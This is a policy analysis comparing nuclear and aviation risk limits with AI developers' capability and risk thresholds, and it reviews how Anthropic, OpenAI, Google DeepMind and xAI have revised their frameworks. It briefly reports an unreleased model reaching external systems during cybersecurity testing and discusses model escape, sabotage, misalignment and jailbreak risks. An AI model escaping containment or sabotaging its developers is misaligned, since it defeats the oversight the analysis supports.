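In 1990 the Commission had evidence that the health objectives did not determine its requirements. Risk assessments suggested that a sample of plants was safer than the objectives required. Under a strict two-tier scheme, that margin would have been a reason to consider relaxing the requirements. The NRC memo said the margin "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism" in the rules, and concluded that the estimates were too uncertain for numeric objectives to serve as licensing standards.

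The Commission didn't tighten the limits when designers could do better, either. In 1990, the industry was aiming in new reactors for a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000. The Commission welcomed the target but refused to make it a requirement, although it expected new designs to be safer than old ones.

The health objectives count only deaths, so they were also little help with other harms, such as the economic damage when a large release contaminates land. NRC staff considered a separate goal for land contamination in 2000 but advised against it because they couldn't predict the consequences of severe accidents well enough. The Fukushima meltdowns in 2011 reopened the question of how US rules should treat economic damage. Most of the advisory committee wanted to explore wider changes, but in 2013 the Commission chose the narrower option of updating its guidance on costs and benefits.

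The 1983 version of the policy also excluded sabotage from its numeric limits because there was no basis for measuring the risk. The Commission promised to keep that risk very low by other means. Nuclear power therefore offers experience with numeric limits on accidents, but not on the deliberate misuse that concerns AI developers.

Even for accidents, the NRC had to decide how to treat uncertain estimates. It compares the mean estimate with the goal, which is more cautious than using the median when the highest estimates are far above the rest. For example, if analysts consider core damage frequencies of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 equally likely, the median equals the working limit of 1 in 10,000, but the mean is almost four times the limit. But the mean doesn't show how confident anyone should be that a plant meets the goal. NRC staff acknowledged that in practice they had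 used the safety goals without stating confidence levels (NRC, 1997).

### Why the NRC kept the objectives out of its new rule

The NRC recently considered turning the health objectives into binding limits for advanced reactors. Its staff put them in a draft of Part 53, a new, optional set of licensing rules. Commissioner Caputo deleted them in *Summary of Commissioner Caputo’s Substantive Edits to SECY-23-0021*. She argued that the Commission had always meant its safety goals to apply to plants in general, not to individual plants. She also argued that limits based purely on risk conflict with the agency's duty to consider costs when a rule goes beyond adequate protection.

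The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53* makes a more practical objection, that an operator could never show it was complying because the permitted health effects are too small to measure while a plant is running. This is a good objection to a limit that operators must continuously show they meet, but a weaker one to a limit that regulators check by calculation before they issue a licence.

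The Commission rejected the binding limits in March 2024. Its instructions in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2024) told staff to let each applicant propose its own measure of total plant risk and explain how to calculate it. Staff were also to look for ways to prevent an applicant from changing the measure later without permission. But meeting the measure would not by itself prove adequate protection, because "no single regulatory requirement governs whether a plant is 'safe enough.'"

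Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* reports. In its response to public comments, the NRC (2026) says that applicants may still use the health objectives but don't have to. One commenter wanted the agency to set a number for acceptable risk. Another thought it unrealistic to expect a company to develop a new risk measure within a single application, because the NRC had taken years to develop the existing ones. That commenter predicted that applicants would default to the health objectives. The NRC disagreed and promised further guidance.

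Part 53 resembles a scheme in which each AI company chooses its own risk threshold, except that a regulator must approve the choice. Requiring approval would make it harder for a company to calculate its risk and then announce a matching limit, but it wouldn't ensure that different companies accept similar levels of risk.

### One failure in a billion flight-hours

In US aviation, a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, according to 1988 federal guidance cited by Koessler and colleagues. The limit applies to each such failure separately. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight-hours, roughly a tenth of which came from failures of aircraft systems. That gave a target of one in ten million per flight-hour for all systems together, which they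 divided equally among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures. An aircraft with 200 possible catastrophic failures could therefore meet the limit for each one and still have twice the intended total risk.

For hardware, the limit directly affects how many parts an aircraft needs. If a part fails once in 10,000 flight-hours and two such parts fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 100 million, ten times the limit. Adding a third part brings the chance that all three fail down to one in a trillion. If regulators loosened the limit tenfold, two parts would be enough.

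Software is different because its failures come from design mistakes, not wear. Every copy contains the same mistake, so installing three copies doesn't help. Engineers also can't look up the failure rate of a newly written program, as they can for a pump that thousands of aircraft already use, so they would have to test the program itself.

If failures occur at a constant rate, a tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below some limit needs a failure-free test about three times as long as the average interval the limit allows:

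required test time ≈ 3 ÷ permitted failures per hour

Testing software for a failure rate of one in a billion hours would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one computer. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need about 340 years. If the program fails during the test and the engineers correct it, they have a new program and, strictly, must start again. The test conditions also have to match those in flight.

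*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written by Butler and Finelli at NASA's Langley Research Center, argues that statistical methods can't remove the need for excessive testing. That holds for *reliability growth models*, which use the record of past failures and corrections to predict future reliability. If the time between failures has risen to 1,000 hours, a prediction of a billion hours is a million times what has been observed.

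Another idea is to have separate teams write different versions of the same program, so that one version can take over if another fails. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But the teams may misunderstand the same requirement or find the same situation difficult. If just 1% of one version's failures coincide with the other's, both fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred times as often as the limit allows. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

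### Rules for how to write the software

Aviation regulators therefore control how companies develop software. They accept an industry standard called DO-178C, which assigns software to one of five *assurance levels* according to the worst effect its failure could have. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. Higher levels require more evidence. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and people who didn't write the software must check more of the work.

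The standard bases software requirements on the severity of the possible failure and doesn't assign a failure rate to any level. If regulators changed the limit from one in a billion to one in 100 million, software that could cause a catastrophe would still be level A, and its developers would have to do the same work. By the test used for AI risk thresholds, the number therefore has no practical effect on software, although it does constrain the hardware on the same aircraft.

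Under this arrangement, an auditor can check before the first flight whether the tests covered every condition, and careful development should produce fewer dangerous mistakes. But nobody can say how many fewer, so it doesn't follow that level A software meets the limit. Littlewood finds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Ladkin (2005) thinks engineers should stop claiming ultra-low rates of dangerous failure that they can't demonstrate.

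Ashmore (2014) shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can usefully quantify software reliability in at least one case, but expects it to be impractical in others. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Similarly, an AI developer that has met security level 3 might stop there, even if it could estimate how often thieves would still succeed and find a cheap way to stop more of them.

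### What carries over to AI

AI developers can't demonstrate even a much looser limit from experience. By the same formula, showing with 95% confidence that a model has less than a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would take about 300 years of operation without one. Ten equally risky models would need 30 years, and companies replace their models long before that. Nuclear operators can't wait for such evidence either, since 100 reactors would have to run for 300 years without core damage to demonstrate a yearly rate below 1 in 10,000. But unlike AI developers, they can estimate the risk from component failure records, and the design they analyse may stay in service for decades.

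Developers can support some narrower claims by running millions of automated tests. If a filter blocks every one of three million randomly chosen harmful requests, its failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below one in a million. But attackers don't choose requests at random, so determined attackers could succeed much more often.

Nuclear regulators' use of intermediate events, such as core damage, is more promising. Core damage is easier to estimate than deaths, but its frequency is still a probability of something going wrong, unlike a test score. A developer could limit the yearly chance that someone steals a model, or that an attacker gets unrestricted help from it. Such a limit would account for attackers without requiring a prediction of the damage in dollars. The developer could make the limit stricter for more capable models, but would still have to check occasionally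 that it kept the final harm acceptable, as NRC staff did when they compared the large-release guideline with the health objectives.

The advisory committee wanted the NRC to judge whether its regulations as a whole kept plants as a class within the safety goals, and to judge individual plants mainly by whether they followed the regulations. This approach would also suit AI. A regulator could use a risk threshold to review every developer's capability thresholds once or twice a year. It would have to work much faster than the NRC did on the large-release guideline, because AI tests quickly become obsolete.

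That review needs an institution that can reject a company's estimate. The NRC licenses plants and employs its own risk analysts, whereas AI companies mostly assess their own models. Political pressure can affect a regulator too. President Trump signed four executive orders in May 2025 to speed up reactor construction and approvals, and the NRC has since proposed new licensing rules to remove what its chairman, Ho Nieh, calls "unnecessary conservatism". In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement* reported a proposal to drop the requirement to keep radiation as low as reasonably achievable. Nieh said the agency was not lowering the standard for safety. Outsiders could test that claim by comparing the estimated cancer risk near plants, before and after the change, with the 0.1% objective. Operators would first have to publish estimates calculated in the same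 way.

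## Do risk thresholds drive revisions of capability thresholds?

No developer appears to have changed a capability threshold because a numeric risk estimate was above or below a stated limit. Developers have revised their thresholds many times since 2023, but for other reasons, such as unclear definitions, outdated tests, incidents and competition. None of them seems to have a numeric risk threshold, so these revisions can't show whether one would have worked.

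### Four ways the upper tier can fail

The simplest failure is that a company never states a risk limit. If it then raises its Cybench threshold from 60% to 70%, nobody can check whether the change is consistent with the amount of risk it accepts.

A company can also state a risk limit without showing how it translates into a capability score. It might publish a limit of "1% a year" beside a score of 60% but keep its risk model private, so outsiders can't work out what score the limit implies.

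Even a company that publishes the whole calculation may have picked its estimates to fit a threshold it already wanted. In the worked example, assuming 10 attacks a year instead of 20 raises the threshold from 60% to about 70%, so a company that wants 70% could justify it by choosing an expert who estimates 10.

Finally, the company may do the calculation honestly and then override the result. For example, it might keep the threshold at 60% even though the best estimate of 40 attacks a year implies about 45%. The GovAI proposal allows this, and it is sometimes reasonable. It becomes a failure if the company gives no good reason, or if it overrides every result it dislikes.

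Outsiders can't catch a company overriding a risk estimate it didn't publish, or show that it fitted its estimates to a limit it never stated. Publishing estimates and limits therefore exposes a company to more criticism than publishing nothing, which may discourage voluntary disclosure.

### Do advance limits make companies more honest?

Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk limit in advance curbs motivated reasoning. A company that has already built a model has strong incentives to decide that the model's risk is acceptable, however high it is. They also acknowledge that the limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Because risk estimates are uncertain and partly subjective, a company can steer them towards the answer it wants and still look rigorous.

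Both claims can be true, and which effect is stronger depends on how far the company would have to change its estimate. Suppose the company in the worked example has a new model that scores 62%, slightly above its threshold of 60%. At the estimated 20 attacks a year, the model would add about 1.15 percentage points of risk, which exceeds the limit of one point. The limit prevents managers from calling 1.15 points tolerable, but if their analysts lower the estimate from 20 attacks to 17, the added risk falls to 0.98 points and the model passes. Reasonable estimates ran from 10 to 100, so nobody could prove that 17 was wrong.

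A model that scored 80% would be much harder to excuse, because the company would have to claim that criminals make no more than five attempts a year, half the lowest reasonable estimate. A limit set in advance therefore protects better against large breaches than small ones. Better evidence would make it effective against small breaches too. If police records put the number of attempts between 19 and 21 a year, even the 62% model would exceed the limit on any honest estimate.

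Koessler and colleagues expect a weaker incentive to underestimate risk when the estimates only help to set capability thresholds, because their effect on any particular decision is less obvious. That is plausible when a company sets a threshold long before any model comes near it, since it doesn't yet know which estimate will be convenient. But it does know when it revises the threshold with a finished model just above the line. A company could reduce the temptation by applying any looser threshold only to models it starts training afterwards.

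### What moved Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and keeps a public log of the changes. The log contains no numeric risk estimate for any of the revisions below.

| Date | Change | Reason given | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The ability to replicate autonomously prompts more testing, not automatic safeguards | This level of ability doesn't need the stronger safeguards | Looser |
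| March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than existing safeguards | Stricter |
| February 2026 | Many safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | One company acting alone could make the world less safe | Less binding |
| May 2026 | New definition of help with novel weapons | To match the threat more closely | Mixed |
| July 2026 | AI that only offsets a slowdown in progress doesn't meet the AI research threshold | A steady pace doesn't suggest further acceleration | Narrower |

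The October 2024 change looks most like a revision that a risk threshold could have produced. Anthropic had decided that models able to copy and sustain themselves at the level it first had in mind didn't need its stronger safeguards. That is a judgement about risk, and it may have been correct. In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues had observed that companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability *could* cause great harm, not how likely the harm was, which can make thresholds too strict. But without a risk estimate, readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the threshold because it was too strict or because it had become inconvenient.

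In May 2025, Anthropic reasoned in a similar way about a safeguard. It dropped the requirement that its security standard prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people getting an unrestricted model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on almost any request than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model anyway, so they hardly affected the level of risk. This argument compares two probabilities and would be easy to put in a risk model, but Anthropic gave no figure for either.

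The February 2026 rewrite was mainly a response to competition. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that, under earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this promise because less careful rivals might not pause, though it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that the policy had always allowed such a revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

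Anthropic withdrew a promise to keep risk acceptable before the promise could become burdensome. This resembles an override, but Anthropic had never put a number on "acceptable", so there was no estimate to set aside. Since there was no upper tier to fail, the case only shows what a company can do without one.

The rewrite also removed a capability threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, didn't cross this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was increasingly difficult and more subjective than the company would like. The timing invites suspicion, but Anthropic may have given up little protection. A model that crossed the threshold would mainly have required a written case about the risks of misalignment, and Anthropic had already promised such reports for every model clearly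 more capable than Opus 4.5. The new policy also has a separate threshold for models that could sabotage their developer's work. Determining how much protection was lost would require estimating the risk before and after the change.

It is hard to tell whether the May 2026 revision is stricter or looser. The February wording covered models that could "significantly help" skilled teams make weapons with effects far beyond those of COVID-19. The new wording covers weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse, so it includes smaller catastrophes. But the model must now be able to replace the scarce specialists such a team would otherwise need, which is a higher bar than significant help. With a risk model, Anthropic could have calculated which change had the larger effect. For example, if the number of possible attacks doubled under the new definition, but the higher capability bar permitted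 models that gave three times as much help, total permitted risk would rise sixfold.

If Anthropic's view of risk determined its capability thresholds, the thresholds should tend to change along with the ratings in its Risk Reports. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a personal blog post on ai.rud.is, the company's ratings worsened between February and August for two of its four threats, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings (from "very low" to "low") and known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The February and July versions of Anthropic's policy define the capability thresholds for both threats in the same words. Anthropic redefined only the thresholds for the other two threats, novel weapons and automated research.

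This is weak evidence, because a worse rating doesn't always mean a new threshold is needed. The weapons rating changed after Anthropic discovered a gap in its safeguards, and the right response is to close that gap. Still, one would expect this pattern if the company assesses risk and defines thresholds separately.

### An estimate just below the line

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated AI research more than any other. In February 2026, the threshold applied to a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, the company specified that it meant doubling the pace of AI progress, which is harder because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace. If models normally improve each year by as much as a ninefold increase in effective computing power would allow,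 doubling the pace means the equivalent of an 81-fold increase in a year.

Under the July version, Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as met if AI tools doubled the pace of research but other sources of progress dried up, so that models kept improving at the old rate. This is because it wants to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and a steady pace gives less reason to expect that. The argument is reasonable, but the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

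Anthropic then had to decide whether it had reached the threshold. In its public August Risk Report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR, the outside evaluator, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

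METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads the published evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

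None of this shows that Anthropic lowered its estimate to stay under the threshold, and it was candid about the uncertainty in the private version. But the episode weakens the objection that risk thresholds would give companies a reason to report figures just below them. Any numeric threshold does that, and here the number was part of a capability threshold. Adding a risk threshold wouldn't introduce this incentive, although risk estimates are less certain and so easier to adjust.

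On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the second statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress.

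Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A company can evidently take costly precautions without a numeric risk limit. But a limit would give it a natural point to resume releases, when its estimate of the risk fell below the limit.

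### Revisions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks in opposite directions on closely related dangers. OpenAI's 2023 framework had capability levels for persuasion, but in April 2025 the company dropped the category and said it would deal with persuasion through other policies. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The companies' models may differ, or one company may have been wrong. Neither had stated how much risk from persuasion it would accept, so outsiders had no common measure for comparing the two decisions.

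OpenAI's next revision followed an incident in which an unreleased model reached external systems during cybersecurity testing. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting its safety rules. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

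An incident like this is evidence about risk. Suppose OpenAI had estimated a 2% yearly chance that a model would escape its test environment. One escape in the first year should make the company take a higher estimate much more seriously, though it wouldn't disprove the 2% figure. The company could then use the higher estimate in its risk model to see how far its capability thresholds needed to fall. Without such a model, it would know that something had to change but would have to guess how much.

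The most suspicious case is xAI's. The company removed thresholds that had appeared in a draft of its framework, and Grok 4's cybersecurity results exceeded them. The thresholds may have been too low. If xAI had published a risk limit and a risk estimate for a model at Grok 4's level, it could have shown that the risk was acceptable and the draft too strict. Because it didn't, outsiders can't tell whether xAI was correcting a mistake or removing thresholds that had become inconvenient.

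In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a capability threshold but seems harmless, the company will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to be cautious about a model that is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He would rather they honoured thresholds even when a breach seems not to count. But a company that can never correct a mistaken threshold will set vague or very high ones. As a compromise, a company with a risk threshold could be allowed to raise a capability threshold that a model has crossed, provided it first publishes an estimate showing that the risk at the new level is within the risk threshold.

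Companies often don't explain revisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that some commitments have weakened over time without clear justification, and that without change logs outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from backsliding. Anthropic solves part of this problem by giving reasons in its change log. It would solve more of it by also stating the amounts of risk involved.

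### When competitors set the baseline

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

That condition is less demanding than it sounds. Suppose criminals have a 3% yearly chance of causing a $500 million attack without AI, and a 7% chance if they can use either of two equally capable, unprotected models. Once one company has released its model, the other can correctly calculate that releasing a second adds almost no risk, because criminals can already use the first. After the second release, the first company can make the same calculation about keeping its own model on sale. Both companies find a marginal risk close to zero, well within a one-percentage-point limit, even though the two models together raise the yearly chance of an attack by four points.

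This can happen even when every company calculates correctly and honestly. Each takes the other's model as given, so neither counts the harm that either model alone would be enough to cause. The remedy is to estimate the combined effect of all comparable models against a world without them, and only then divide the total among the companies. A regulator or an industry body would have to collect the figures, because one company's figures are not enough.

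Anthropic also has commitments that depend on what competitors do, but these mostly make it more cautious. If it has strong evidence that every rival with a model capable of automating AI research can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay its own models until it can match or exceed their protection. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

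Neither commitment applies when rivals are close behind with weak safeguards, nor does Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly in the lead. This is the situation in which a company is most tempted to lower its standards. Anthropic does require itself to explain more in this situation if it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and it justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals. It must then describe its rivals' safeguards, its own benefits to the world, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. But Anthropic decides what counts as high. If there were a numeric limit on industry-wide risk, an outside estimate could trigger the explanation instead.

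### Remedies

A company that states no limit needs to state one, and better estimates will not substitute for that. The other three failures have several possible remedies, and Anthropic has already tried non-numeric versions of some of them.

Publishing the derivation would let outsiders see whether a risk limit implies the company's capability thresholds. Secrecy is the main obstacle. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason to withhold details of research methods, but it applies much less to estimates of how many criminal groups exist or how often their attacks succeed. A company could therefore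 publish more of the derivation for cyberattacks than for automated research.

Outside estimators make it harder for a company to choose convenient figures, and some have already disagreed with a company in public. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Estimators' independence depends on the terms they work under. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an arrangement that let Anthropic veto or redact it. Anthropic did neither, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a criticism in advance.

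Under its current policy, Anthropic excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company and seeks ones who don't depend on its business. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice and can also demand an outside review. These protections are useful, but reviewers can still only judge whether a word such as "low" is fair. If Anthropic stated a limit of 0.1% a year, reviewers could estimate the risk themselves and say whether it was above that limit.

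Koessler and colleagues also suggest estimating each step separately. For a biological attack, one expert might estimate how much a model helps with planning, another how much it helps with acquiring materials, and others how much it helps with production, formulation and release. An expert who sees only one step can't easily adjust the total to fit a threshold.

The method fails if the experts are all biased in the same direction. If five experts each lower one probability by 10%, the product falls by 41%. The company should therefore avoid telling them its threshold or which answer it would prefer. It should also decide beforehand which formula it will use to combine their answers. Otherwise, whoever combines them could drop an expert whose estimate is inconvenient or add a step that lowers the result.

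*Dated reviews* prevent a company from waiting for a convenient moment to reconsider. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had to review its earlier report and say where its safeguards had departed from what it had described. It disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded its February verdict (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). This is the best evidence so far that a scheduled review can make a company correct an overly favourable estimate.

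Setting a date for a review does not settle what a company must do with the result. Anthropic changed its rating, but its policy did not specify how much worse a rating had to be before a capability threshold moved. In a two-tier scheme, the review would end with a recalculation. For example, if filters removed three quarters of a model's uplift but were off for a tenth of its use, the average reduction would fall from 75% to 67.5%. The company would check whether that was still enough, and whether attackers could have found the unprotected part, in which case the average would overstate the protection.

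The last remedy is a *duty to explain any override*, which would make repeated overrides visible. An explanation should include the estimate, the limit, the reason for the override and the date the decision expires. The decision needs an expiry date because a threshold that a company keeps "for now" tends to stay. If a company cites unreliable estimates at three reviews in a row, its board or regulator can ask what it has done to improve them.

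These remedies work best together. Outside estimators can check a result, but the public has to take their word for it unless the derivation is published. Publishing the derivation shows every assumption, including the convenient ones, but without outside estimators, the job of challenging them falls to people with less information.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and *embedded evaluators*, who are outsiders working inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. They would be well placed to notice when analysts changed an estimate shortly before a release, which someone who reads only the finished report could easily miss.

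### Risk reports and safety cases

A *safety case* is another possible link between a stated limit and a decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as organised, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe" for a particular use. For advanced AI, a developer typically argues that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

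A risk threshold could define the word "acceptably". A developer could make its main claim "this model adds less than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a $500 million attack" and use the risk model to support it. If the limit fell to 0.1 points, the same evidence might no longer be enough, and the developer would then need stronger safeguards or a less capable model. But a developer can also simply claim that "the risk is acceptable", and then the case only shows that the evidence meets the developer's own undisclosed standard.

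OpenAI issued guidelines on safety cases in September 2026. Such guidelines can improve an argument, but they connect capability thresholds to a risk threshold only if they require the developer to state a limit on risk. OpenAI has not stated one in its main frameworks.

Anthropic has moved towards arguments of this kind. It used to specify a fixed list of safeguards for each capability level, but found such lists too rigid for future models. It now asks what a developer would have to show, which leaves room for better safeguards but also for more disagreement about what counts as a strong argument. With a fixed list, an auditor at least knows what to look for. A numeric limit could restore some of that precision without prescribing particular safeguards.

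Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August already has most of the structure this would need. Anthropic breaks its argument about misalignment into claims, many of them about probability. One is that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

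Readers can turn those words into very different numbers. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 60% chance that the safeguards would hold, the chance of severe misalignment with failed safeguards is 2%. A second reader who takes the phrases to mean 0.5% and 70% would get 0.15%. With a limit of 1%, the first reader would want stronger safeguards and the second would see no need for them. Anthropic could make its intended meaning clear by attaching a numeric range to each claim, without changing the argument.
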